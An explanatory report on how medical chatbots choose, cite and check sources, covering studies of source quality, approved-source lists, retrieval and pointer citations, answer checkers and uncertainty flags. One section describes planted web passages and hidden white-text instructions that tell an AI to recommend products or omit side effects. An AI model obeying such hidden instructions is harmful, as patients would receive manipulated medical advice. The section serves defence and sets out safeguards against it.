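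About 17% of the for-profit links, or roughly 200, led to clinics that did not sell stem cells. They offered applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to attract people searching for them. If so, the pages gave the clinics an easy way into a chatbot's answers, and it did not depend on the quality of their information.

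Retracted papers come from credible publishers that have since disowned them. Researchers at the University of Tennessee asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It referred to the retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. In a larger test published in 2025, Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 papers, 30 times each, that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction.

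Both models are old, and GPT-4o mini had to judge the papers without looking them up. This is also one of the easier faults to fix, because PubMed marks retracted papers and the Retraction Watch database is free to search. Software can check a paper's identifier against these records before a patient sees it. This check can't do much about a web page that repeats a retracted finding without citing the paper.

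A source can also be accurate in the country where it was written and misleading in another. The Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity, searched Google for the symptoms and tests of vaginal cancer, and the AI summary at the top of the results included a Pap test. PIF's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* explains that a Pap test is an older form of cervical screening, which looks for cell changes that could lead to cervical cancer. England, Scotland and Wales have replaced it, though American doctors still use it. The charity called the result "completely wrong", and got different answers from different sources when it repeated the search.

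The summary's claim may have come from a real source. The US National Cancer Institute lists the Pap test among those that can help diagnose vaginal cancer, since it can sometimes pick up abnormal vaginal cells. A British woman who read the summary might assume that a clear cervical screening result had ruled out vaginal cancer, and put off seeing a doctor about bleeding. An American page can be authentic, credible and defensible in its own setting and still harm her.

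### How well models judge a source by themselves

The form of a document affects whether a model accepts its claims. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues gave 20 models false medical claims in several settings. They inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, such as telling a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. They also tested the models on health myths collected from Reddit. The models accepted almost half of the false claims in the discharge notes and about 9% of those from Reddit.

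The false claims in the hospital notes differed from those on Reddit, so the results don't show that models are more likely to accept a claim because it comes from a hospital rather than a forum. Myths on Reddit tend to be well known, and their rebuttals probably appear many times in a model's training data. The researchers had only just written the false recommendations in the notes, so nobody had rebutted them.

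A fairer comparison keeps the claim the same and changes how it is presented. Adding a senior doctor's endorsement raised the models' acceptance of false claims only slightly, from about 32% to 35%, while an appeal to popularity, such as "everyone knows this works", lowered it to about 12%. The models seem to have learned to discount claims backed by popularity, but not false claims in professional language. The differences between models were larger than either effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the most reliable model accepted just over 10% of false claims and the worst more than half, and that developers have since updated many of the models.

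The surgical study by Sidhu and colleagues examined which sources chatbots choose when patients ask ordinary questions. The three researchers, all clinicians, rated the quality of each genuine reference from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Chatbot | References classed as hallucinated | Mean quality of genuine references |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 0% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | 25% | 4.4 |
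| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 4.3 |
| Grok 3 | 34% | 4.3 |
| Perplexity Research | 0% | 4.1 |
| Perplexity Search | 0% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 3.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.9% | 2.4 |

Grok 3 performed worst on hallucinated references, though its real references were among the best. ChatGPT-5 rarely invented references but used poor sources. More than half of its references came from health information portals, news sites and blogs, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. A hospital that compared the two chatbots only on invented references would wrongly rank ChatGPT-5 above Grok 3 for source quality, while a comparison based only on source quality would miss Grok 3's invented references.

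ChatGPT-5 Think runs on the same underlying model as ChatGPT-5, so the gap between 2.4 and 4.5 probably comes from how each version searches and how long it reasons. Asking for references also raised Perplexity Research's average from 3.8 to 4.3.

The three raters agreed closely, but they had discussed the scoring rules beforehand. The scores also largely follow the type of source, with journal articles scoring well and blogs poorly. They therefore measure credibility, not whether a given article was right or whether a patient recovering from a hernia repair could understand it.

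### The case for approved lists

These results favour a list drawn up by people. Models can't yet be relied on to notice a bad source, and patients can't be expected to do it for them. DeVerna and colleagues point out that health agencies used to vet a small number of advisories before release, and that they could not check the millions of versions AI systems now write. But a clinical team can review a few hundred publishers. With a list, patients and regulators also have someone to complain to when a source turns out to be wrong.

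Lists of approved sources are good at excluding untrustworthy publishers but much weaker at keeping out errors by reputable ones. Any sensible list would have kept out the bixonimania preprints and the stem cell clinics. A list that approves whole journals would have let in their retracted papers unless someone also checked for retractions. The Pap test error could also have got through, because almost any list would include an American cancer institute.

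### The case against them

The most serious objection to a list of approved sources is that official sources can be wrong, and a list can make their errors worse. A chatbot that searches the open web and retrieves the CDC's rewritten page will probably also retrieve pages that contradict it. A chatbot restricted to federal sources has fewer chances to find those pages, and it presents what it retrieves with the authority of the state. This objection applies mainly to lists that a single body controls.

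A narrow list of approved sources also excludes good ones. In the stem cell study, government and other public institutions supplied 3.7% of the links, while research institutions supplied 49.1%. A rule that allowed only public bodies would have removed the clinics, but also the research institutions and nearly every other source.

Gaps are likely to be worst for rare conditions. Orphanet, a European reference database, lists more than 6,000 rare diseases, far more than any general website for patients covers. The best information on a rare disease may be a specialist centre's leaflet, a few case reports or the website of a charity run by parents. Such a charity may not have the staff to document its process or the money to apply for a quality mark. When the approved sources contain nothing, the chatbot has to decline, search more widely or answer from its training. Models are most likely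 to invent references on little-studied subjects like these.

Lists also tend to reflect the country they were compiled in. Most of the references in the surgical study came from the US or the UK. This was partly to be expected because the researchers asked only in English, but a patient in Kenya or India who asks in English will get the same pages. These may recommend tests that the local clinic doesn't offer, or leave out diseases that are common in the area. Copilot Health draws on organisations from 50 countries, which should help if the software also picks the right country for each patient. So far Microsoft offers the service only in the US.

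Money can also affect which sources are approved, because a fee for a quality mark favours large producers and a licence favours publishers that can negotiate one. Neither is evidence that the information is bad, and doing without approved sources does not remove commercial influence, as the stem cell clinics show. A developer can reduce the problem by publishing its list of sources, its criteria and any payments, so that outsiders can see which sources paid or were paid to be included.

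Most of these objections apply to a list written by one body whose approvals never expire, not to approval itself. A safer list would draw on several independent bodies, approve a dated version of each page, and review the page again after any major change. This costs more, and the bodies will sometimes disagree. In 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics began to diverge from the CDC's advice on childhood vaccines. A chatbot that accepted both sources could tell parents that they differ and link to each, while one that used only official sources might never mention the Academy's advice.

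## How a system can be limited to approved sources

A list of approved sources protects patients only if the software enforces it. A model told to "use only NHS pages" can still answer from its training. Developers can limit the model more firmly by controlling which documents the software searches and what it displays.

### From a collection of pages to an answer

Suppose a health service builds a chatbot that answers only from its own patient information pages, and someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with ramipril.

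Developers do most of the work before a user asks a question. They copy the approved pages and record each page's title, publisher, web address, last review date and copy date. Without those dates, nobody could tell later whether an answer came from the current version of a page.

Software then splits the pages into passages, and a badly placed cut can change what a passage means. If "Tell your doctor before you take any of these" falls in one passage and the list that includes ibuprofen falls in the next, a search may find the list without the warning. Developers can reduce this risk by attaching the page's title and section heading to every passage. One of the systems tested in *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) used this method. It split a London hospital's acute care guidelines into 987 passages averaging 31 words.

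When the question comes in, the software looks for passages that match it. It usually turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then compares the lists with a measure called cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), that of a passage on ramipril and painkillers is (0.6, 0.8), and that of a passage on ibuprofen gel is (1, 0). The passages' similarities to the question are 0.96 and 0.80, so the passage on ramipril ranks higher.

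A passage with a high score shares a subject with the question but may not contain the answer. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged the passages that a typical system retrieved for 200 questions, half of them from patients. For the patients' questions, 28% of the top 16 passages contained a fact that the answer needed, and for a quarter of the questions none did. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small model used some of that material in its answer.

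From here, as in any chatbot with retrieval, the model labels its statements and the software turns the labels into footnotes. A tightly limited system also instructs the model to use only the supplied passages, and it checks the footnotes to determine whether to show the answer.

### Pointers in place of written references

Each label points to a stored record. Suppose the software supplies five passages, labelled 1 to 5, and the model puts label 2 after a sentence about ramipril. The software looks up record 2 and prints its title, link and date in a footnote. If the model writes label 9, the software finds no record and prints no footnote. The model never writes a title, an author or a DOI, so it can't invent one. The software can print footnotes only for works in its records, however unreliable the model is.

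Willison, a software developer, traces a version of this idea to Matt Yeung's "Deterministic Quoting", in which software copies quotations from the source so that the model cannot alter them. Anthropic now offers developers a built-in feature that provides pointers to source passages. Its software splits each document into sentences, the model marks the sentences it is citing, and the software converts each mark into the quoted text and its location. Anthropic's developer guide, *Citations*, describes the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

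The system can guarantee that a pointer is valid, but not that the sentence before it is accurate. A sentence wrongly saying that ibuprofen is safe to take with ramipril could still carry a valid pointer to the NHS page. A pointer also reproduces any mistake in the stored record, such as a wrong date.

The guarantee also does not cover references that the model writes into the answer itself. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the models could cite retrieved passages, but 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B matched none of them. The researchers checked some of these unmatched references by hand and could not confirm that 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's existed. A system that relies on pointers therefore has to block or remove every other reference.

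Another approach is to let the model write a reference and then correct it against a database. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on the 931 papers they had used to measure errors in models with web search. Their software looked up each paper in publishers' records, and the model then revised its draft to match. The share of references with every detail correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the details that had been right became wrong. Separating the tasks was safer than combining them. When two of the models had to search, look up the record and write the reference in one process, 4.8% of the correct details became wrong.

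The lookup was much better at fixing a wrong volume number than at detecting a wrong paper. In 14 of the drafts, the model had taken most of the details from a different work, and the revision fully corrected only two of those drafts. Lookups also failed more often for recent papers, which databases may not have indexed yet.

### What a checker removes, and what it lets through

With pointers, software can easily check that a source exists by confirming that the record is in the collection, the link still opens and nobody has withdrawn the page. Checking that a passage supports a statement takes longer because a second model has to compare the two, and that model will sometimes be wrong.

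Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers, and 100 of them contain a citation that doesn't support its statement. The checker catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 good answers. The system shows the other 865, of which 10 are faulty:

$$\frac{100-90}{(100-90)+(900-45)}=\frac{10}{865}\approx 1.2\%$$

The checker has cut the share of faulty answers from 10% to 1.2%. But it also leaves 135 patients without an answer, 45 of whom would have received a sound one.

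How well this works depends heavily on the model that writes the answers. The table shows the same hypothetical checker applied to three models. The checker catches 90% of faulty answers and rejects 5% of good ones.

| Faulty answers per 1,000 written | Shown | Faulty among those shown | Withheld | Good among those withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 933 | 2 (0.2%) | 67 | 49 |
| 100 | 865 | 10 (1.2%) | 135 | 45 |
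| 500 | 525 | 50 (9.5%) | 475 | 25 |

The last row is close to what Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o with web search, where nearly half of the answers contained an unsupported statement. Even a good checker lets through almost one faulty answer in ten with a model like that. When the model is very accurate, most of the answers the checker withholds are good.

A system can try to repair a rejected answer before withholding it, by searching again, attaching a better passage or rewriting the statement. Suppose it rewrites all 135 rejected answers and 30 of the new versions are faulty. The same checker would catch 27 of the 30 and reject about five of the 105 good ones. The system would then show 968 answers, 13 of them faulty (1.3%), and withhold only 32. That seems worthwhile if the checker is as accurate on rewritten answers as on first attempts. But a model that keeps rewriting until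 it passes may end up with wording that the checker misjudges, so developers should limit the number of attempts.

Deleting only the unsupported sentence can make an answer unsafe. If an answer reads "Some people with high blood pressure can take ibuprofen. Don't take it with ramipril and a water tablet", and the checker rejects only the citation for the warning, the patient sees only the reassurance. A safer rule is to withhold the whole answer when the unsupported sentence contains a warning or a condition.

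### Four strengths of limitation

Developers can limit a chatbot loosely or tightly, and a tighter limit usually leaves more questions unanswered.

| Limitation | What it guarantees | What it costs in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | Nothing, because the model may write references from memory | Almost nothing |
| Preferring good sites in an open web search | That footnotes lead to pages the search found, if the software supplies the links | Little, because the search can fall back on other sites |
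| Answering only from a closed collection | That every footnote leads to an approved page, if the system uses pointers | Every question the collection doesn't cover, and some that it does |
| Showing only text written by experts | That every sentence is one an expert wrote, though it may not answer the question | Every question for which nobody has written a suitable passage |

None of the four guarantees that the answer is right for the patient.

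Asking for citations is the weakest limit, as the tests of models without web search showed. Developers can set a stricter one by restricting web search to approved sites, without building their own collection of sources. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Perplexity on 130 neurology questions in March 2025. Each version answered the questions with the whole web available, and again with the search restricted to two sites, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists rated 3,640 answers, including some from OpenEvidence, without knowing which system had written each one.

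The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic version and from about 80% to 88% and 89% for the two stronger ones. OpenEvidence, which searches its own index of medical literature, scored 82%. When the basic version cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal, its odds of a better rating were half as high. The strongest version showed no significant difference, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor pages.

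These gains are probably close to the best case. The researchers wrote the questions from the Academy's guidelines, so the two permitted sites almost always contained the answer. A patient who asked the restricted system about ibuprofen might get nothing useful.

### What a closed collection costs

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, measured that cost with 62 questions about cancer in Japanese. The website of Japan's National Cancer Center covered 31 of them, and the researchers chose the other 31 because it did not. They built one chatbot that answered only from the website, one that answered from Google results and one with no sources. They counted an answer as misinformation if it contained invented facts or made claims without evidence that could harm a patient. The results with GPT-4 were:

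| Source of answers | Questions answered, of 62 | Answers with misinformation | Share of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Center website only | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Google results | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| No sources | 62 | 23 | 37% |

The chatbot limited to a closed collection of sources gave no misinformation, but it also left out useful answers. It gave 22 answers free of misinformation, while GPT-4 without sources gave 39, though some of those were vague.

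The closed chatbot correctly declined all 31 questions that the website did not cover. It also declined nine of the 31 that the website did cover, probably because the search missed the right page. An older model, GPT-3.5, answered 30 of the 31 covered questions from the same website, but two of its answers contained misinformation.

The absence of misinformation is encouraging, but the sample was only 22 answers. If 13% of the system's answers contained misinformation, about one in 20 samples of that size would still contain none. Another limitation is that one reviewer classified most of the answers alone and consulted a second reviewer only when unsure.

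A developer can recover some coverage by letting the model fill gaps in the approved material. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a version of the therapy chatbot Woebot that answered from its own library and generated text only when the library fell short. Another chatbot, TeaBot, could decline to answer when its confidence was too low. Woebot's approach answers more questions, but where the library falls short, its answers are no longer guaranteed to come from approved material. The patient needs to be able to see which parts came from the library.

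### Real citations in unsafe answers

OpenEvidence performed well on neurology but badly in a test on hypospadias, a condition in which the opening of a boy's urethra is not at the tip of the penis. In April 2025, Kang, Yuan and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions that parents had chosen about surgery for the condition (*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, 2026). Two people checked whether each reference was genuine. Eight clinicians rated every answer for safety without being told which chatbot had written it.

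| Chatbot | References | Verifiable | Invented | Severe safety flags | All safety flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 5 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

OpenEvidence received five of the nine severe flags, even though all 47 of its references were verifiable. DeepSeek received no severe flags, but a third of its references were invented, and most of the rest named a guideline without enough detail to look it up.

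OpenEvidence's five severe flags came from three answers, because more than one clinician could flag the same answer. One answer recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for a mild form of the condition, which European guidelines do not support. Another responded to a question about painful or difficult urination after surgery with an academic list of possible causes, even though the child might have had a blocked catheter and needed urgent care. The third understated how long a full recovery takes.

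A real source can still mislead if its context is left out. In one less serious case, OpenEvidence gave parents a reoperation rate of 51.8% without saying that it came from complex repeat surgery. Checking that the paper exists would not catch this, but a good check of whether the paper supports the claim might show that the patients were different.

The study is too small to rank the chatbots, and all five have probably changed since. OpenEvidence is made for clinicians, who would know that a child who can't urinate needs help quickly. But the result is strong evidence against using genuine references as a measure of safety. A collection of research papers may contain nothing that tells a parent when to go to hospital, so a chatbot for patients needs its collection to include pages written for them.

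### Showing only what experts wrote

The strictest limit stops the model from writing the answer. Ive and colleagues gave a model a hospital guideline with numbered lines and asked only for the numbers of the lines that answered the question. Software then printed those lines word for word. The model could pick the wrong lines, but it could not change a dose or drop "not" from a sentence. *ACL-Verbatim* discusses a similar system, VerbatimRAG, that returns only passages copied from its documents.

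Three clinicians rated the answers to 96 questions about acute care. They judged 95.8% relevant and 62.5% "just right" in length and content. None had a major omission, though 29% included unnecessary text. Asking for the smallest safe set of sentences produced shorter answers, but 16.7% of them had a major omission, and a missing warning is usually more dangerous for a patient than an extra paragraph.

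The method worked less well on long documents. With national guidelines averaging more than 5,000 words, GPT-5 mini selected lines totaling 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28. Few patients would read that much to find one instruction. The guidelines were also written for clinicians, and patients would need a collection in plain language. One of the three raters had helped write the hospital questions.

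Exact wording can matter enough to justify these drawbacks. *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* describes a chatbot whose developers considered adding ChatGPT in 2023. They pointed ChatGPT at two trusted British websites, but decided not to send patients any generated answer that an expert had not reviewed. One reason was that experts had worded the standard advice on asthma attacks with extreme care, and a paraphrase could lose something important. Emergency instructions are probably the best case for fixed text, since there are few of them and a mistake can be fatal.

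### Whether retrieval improves the answer

Many studies report that retrieval makes answers more accurate. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared the same models with and without a German guideline on jaw and facial surgery. Retrieval cut the share of answers with hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, according to an automated judge. Accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's score from 52% to 66%, but the benchmark's developers caution that they knew the questions and could choose documents to match.

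Developers may be able to reduce hallucinations without retrieval. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* found that extra training on medical material reduced them about as much as retrieval did. However, extra training leaves no record of which page an answer came from, so it can't provide a pointer to the source.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite with a broader collection. Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers that were fully factual from 68% to 62%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, scored 2.6 percentage points lower with retrieval on medical exam questions and 5.0 points lower on difficult published cases. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites equally mixed results. In one study, retrieval removed every hallucination about the dyes used in medical scans, but in another it lowered the accuracy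 of two of three models on preventive antibiotics.

The difference probably comes from how well the collection fits the questions. In the German study, the questions came from the guideline that the software searched, so the answer was always there. Kim and colleagues searched a large mixture of medical texts, and most of the passages retrieved were irrelevant. A strong model already knows much of such a collection's content, so good passages add little and bad ones can mislead it.

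In one example, GPT-4o described 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had given people that dose. The study measured how the body handles the drug and did not test which dose was safest. Retrieval had supplied a real paper, but the model cited it for a claim the paper did not make.

Retrieval can also make a model leave out facts that the answer needs. When the search missed such a fact, Llama-3.1-8B included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered without retrieval. The model seems to have treated the retrieved passages as complete. This matters because patients can't tell when an answer omits a warning.

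Better searching recovered much of the performance lost with ordinary retrieval. The researchers had the model reason about the question before searching, and trained a filter on the experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages. Every model then scored higher than with ordinary retrieval, although GPT-5.4 still scored about one point lower than with no retrieval. Even with the filter, 36% of the passages cited in a later test were irrelevant.

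Retrieval may be useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because patients can open the source page and clinicians can trace errors. It is also the practical way to use guidance that is newer than the model. But developers should measure its effect on their own questions rather than assume that answers with sources are better.

### Planted passages and hidden instructions

Bad passages can end up in retrieved pages by accident, but people can also put them there on purpose. A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved pages as one run of text, and it can't always distinguish the developer's text from the rest.

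Someone who wants to change a chatbot's answers can publish a page that makes a false claim in the words patients use in their questions. The search then ranks the page highly, and the model repeats the claim and correctly cites the page. They can also hide instructions for AI systems in a page, such as to recommend a certain product or to leave out side effects. If the instructions are in white text on a white background, a patient who opens the cited page will not see them.

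Citation checks are a poor defence against planted passages and hidden instructions. A planted passage does support the false statement that cites it. If a hidden instruction removes a warning, the remaining statements may all still be well supported.

A closed collection gives much better protection, because an attacker first has to get text onto an approved page. An attacker can still do this by hacking the website or, on some pages, through adverts or readers' comments. Developers can copy only the main text of each page, remove anything a human reader couldn't see, and have a person review unexpected changes before they enter the collection.

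An open web search needs more safeguards. The software can mark retrieved text as material to quote, and developers can train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but neither works every time. It also helps to require agreement between independent publishers before the chatbot gives advice that could cause harm. A model that reads web pages should not have access to the patient's records unless it needs them, because this limits the damage a hidden instruction can do.

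If a system prints only lines selected from its collection, a hidden instruction could change which lines the model picks, but it could not make the software print words from outside the collection.

### When guidance changes

A closed collection starts to go out of date on the day the developers copy it. If the software checks for changes every 30 days, a new warning takes an average of 15 days, and up to 30, to reach a patient. That delay may be acceptable for advice on hay fever, but not for a drug recall. For urgent changes, the system needs to receive alerts directly from regulators.

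When a page changes, the software has to replace all of the page's passages at once. Otherwise a search could return the old ibuprofen limit from one passage and the new limit from another, both under the same title. Developers should remove the old version from the search but archive it, so that they can find out which patients received the earlier advice.

A system can also check for drug withdrawals when a patient asks a question. *Trust but Verify (2026)* describes one that extracts the name of any drug in a draft answer and searches for regulators' bans and safety alerts. Its example is rofecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller withdrawn worldwide in 2004 because of heart risks. If a draft recommends rofecoxib for arthritis, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

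The design labels a drug "safe" when the search finds no withdrawal. It would give the same label if the search failed, or if the drug were still on sale but dangerous for this patient. "No withdrawal found" would be a more accurate label.

Reusing saved answers saves money, but a saved answer may be based on a page that has since changed. When Masanneck and colleagues asked OpenEvidence each question four times, it gave the same answer every time, and they suspect that it was reusing saved copies. Developers can avoid outdated answers by recording which passages each saved answer used and deleting the answer when any of them changes.

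Updating the collection does not change what the model learned in training, so the model can still give the old advice. Kim and colleagues advise repeating the comparison with and without retrieval whenever the model, the search software or the collection changes. Adding questions about recently changed doses and time limits would be useful, because a model is most likely to get those wrong from memory.

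## How to mark information as general, uncertain or not about the patient

Even an approved, up-to-date page may not be enough to determine what a particular patient should do. When it isn't, the chatbot needs to flag its answer. One standard disclaimer won't work for every answer, because there are at least five reasons to flag one, and each requires a different response.

### Five reasons for a flag

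| Reason for the flag | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is weak or disputed | In experiments, ibuprofen may block low-dose aspirin's effect on blood clotting, but nobody is sure how much this matters for patients | Better studies, and caution until then |
| The model is unsure of the facts | A chatbot answering from memory gives a different maximum dose each time someone asks | Looking the dose up |
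| The information is old | The advice comes from a notice published in 2009 | Checking for newer guidance |
| The finding comes from people unlike the patient | A study followed healthy adults, but the patient has heart failure | A clinician's judgement |
| A fact about the patient is missing | The patient hasn't named their blood pressure tablets | Asking the patient |

The aspirin example comes from MHRA's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, the British medicines regulator's official information on a slow-release ibuprofen tablet. It describes a real effect as unlikely with occasional use but possible with regular, long-term use. A model can have full confidence in that summary even though the research is uncertain. It can also have low confidence in a dose that was established decades ago.

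Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, carry a disclaimer that ends "AI responses may include mistakes." This warns readers about factual errors, but it doesn't help when the chatbot has no information about which tablets a patient takes, because every sentence in the answer may be correct without applying to that patient. The disclaimer also advises people to consult a professional, which is sound in all five cases, but it doesn't specify what to ask or how soon.

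### The ibuprofen question with the facts filled in

The patient who asked about ibuprofen mentioned only "blood pressure tablets". The right answer also depends on how well their kidneys work, what else they take and which kind of ibuprofen they have.

Doctors check kidney function with a blood test called eGFR, which estimates how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. A result of 90 or more is normal. SDCEP's *Renal conditions* advises Scottish dentists to avoid prescribing NSAIDs if possible in people with mild to moderate kidney impairment, and never to prescribe them in severe impairment. Practice Nurse, a British journal, defines severe impairment as an eGFR below 30. But the advice can be less strict for some people whose kidneys have failed. Kidney Care UK explains that NSAIDs may be safe for people on dialysis who no longer produce urine, though long use is still risky.

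Other medicines can affect whether ibuprofen is safe, even when the patient's kidneys are healthy. The NHS asks people to tell their doctor before taking ibuprofen if they take warfarin, steroids, some diabetes medicines or antidepressants such as sertraline. With sertraline, the main concern is bleeding in the stomach or gut, so a chatbot that asked only about kidneys and blood pressure would miss this risk.

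The type of tablet changes what a dose means. Suppose the chatbot says "take two tablets up to three times a day".

| Tablet | Daily total if the patient follows that advice | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg | 1,200 mg | 1,200 mg |
| 400 mg | 2,400 mg | 1,200 mg |
| 800 mg slow-release | 4,800 mg | 1,600 mg, or 2,400 mg in severe cases |

The advice is correct for the ordinary 200 mg ibuprofen tablet, but with the 400 mg tablet it gives twice the NHS limit. The MHRA warns of a small increase in the risk of heart attack and stroke at 2,400 mg a day, and it advises people with uncontrolled high blood pressure to avoid that dose. The NHS considers ibuprofen gel less likely than tablets to affect other medicines, but its advice to tell a doctor first still applies.

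A poor flag for this question might read:

> This is general information and not medical advice. AI can make mistakes. Please consult a healthcare professional.

A good one might read:

> A pharmacist should check that ibuprofen is safe for you before you take any. I don't know which blood pressure tablets you take, and ibuprofen is riskier with some of them, especially ramipril with a water tablet. I also don't know whether you have kidney disease. If you do, you should not take ibuprofen unless your doctor has agreed to it. The pharmacist will need to know about everything else you take, including antidepressants.

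The good flag begins with what to do, names the missing facts and explains why they matter. It also tells the patient what they can safely do until someone supplies them. Its drawback is that it is about four times as long as the poor one. A chatbot could often shorten it by asking about the patient's tablets and kidneys before answering.

### A tripled risk that may be tiny or serious

A finding about a group can be accurate and still tell one person very little. Drug Safety Update's *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* (2009), a notice from the British regulator, cites a study of otherwise healthy people in which current NSAID users had 3.2 times the risk of acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function. That is a relative risk, and the notice does not give the starting risk it multiplies. If the starting risk is $p$ and the relative risk is $R$, the added risk is

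$$p\,(R-1)$$

The starting risks in this table are made up.

| Starting risk in a year | Risk with an NSAID | Extra cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 in 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 32 in 10,000 | 22 |
| 100 in 10,000 | 320 in 10,000 | 220 |

A chatbot could write "ibuprofen triples your risk of kidney failure" to anyone in the table and attach the same accurate footnote. Someone in the top row might reasonably take ibuprofen for a bad headache, but someone in the bottom row has good reason to refuse it.

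The multiplier is uncertain too. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 5.8, so the number of extra cases in the middle row could be anywhere from 8 to 48. And because the study's participants were otherwise healthy, its result may not apply to the bottom row, where people probably have heart failure or kidney disease. A good flag would say that the study compared healthy people, and that the patient's own risk depends on their age, kidneys and other medicines.

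### Where a system could get each flag

A flag about weak evidence can come from the source. Many medical reviewers use GRADE, a scale that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Software could store that grade with each passage, along with the title and date. It could then print the grade beside any statement based on the passage, so the model would not have to judge the research.

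A grade applies to one outcome, so software has to attach it to the right claim. For example, the evidence that a drug relieves pain may be strong while the evidence on a rare side effect is weak. Pages for patients tend to leave grades out, as the NHS page on ibuprofen does, so developers would have to trace each page back to the guideline or review behind it. A single grade can't express a dispute like the one over childhood vaccines, so in such cases the chatbot should flag the disagreement.

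An answer's tone cannot replace a grade. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, reviewers identified answers about teeth-straightening that raised safety concerns, then checked them for overconfident wording. At least one reviewer found it in 19 of Gemini's 25 such answers, but no reviewer found it in any of Copilot's 17. A filter that searched for overconfident wording would therefore have missed all 17 of Copilot's answers.

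A flag that marks information as old needs a date, and software can easily copy the wrong one. The regulator's notice on NSAIDs dates from May 2009, but its web page is also marked "Published 11 December 2014", presumably because the notice moved to a new site. A system that copied the later date would make the advice look five years newer. The NHS ibuprofen page was last reviewed in August 2025 and lists its next review as due in August 2028, so software could flag such a page when its review is overdue. Old advice isn't necessarily wrong, so the flag should show the date and whether a search found anything newer, though an answer from the model's training has no such date to show.

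To flag when a source doesn't match a patient, the system needs a record of who each source covers. For example, the NHS page is for adults aged 18 or over, so if a question is about a ten-year-old, the system should flag the mismatch or search for the NHS's separate page on children.

When facts about the patient are missing, the system can ask for them. The useful questions are those whose answers would change the advice. For example, taking a water tablet affects whether ibuprofen is safe with ramipril, but the patient's height doesn't. Developers could write a short list of the facts that affect the advice for common medicines, so that the model doesn't have to work them out each time.

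Chatbots already ask questions, but they differ in how often they ask and how many questions they ask. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested three older models on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. Gemini 1.5 Pro asked for more information in 98% of its answers, with one question on average, while GPT-4o asked in 61% but averaged about three questions. More questions aren't always better, because a worried parent may give up before reaching the most important one.

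A chatbot should also treat "no" and "I don't know" differently. In a Kidney Care UK survey, 11% of people with chronic kidney disease had learned of it by seeing it in the NHS App. Most of those who weren't told at the time didn't find out for a year. During that year, they would have answered "no" if asked whether they had kidney disease. A chatbot could instead ask whether the patient has had a recent kidney blood test and what the result was. If the patient hasn't had one, the flag should stay.

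### Calibration

To flag an answer as uncertain, developers need a measure of the model's confidence. They can prompt the model to rate its confidence, read the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer, or ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree. None of these methods is perfect. For instance, token probabilities can be low because there are many good ways to phrase the same advice.

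A measure of a model's confidence is useful only if it is calibrated. If a developer tests a model on 200 questions about medicines, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

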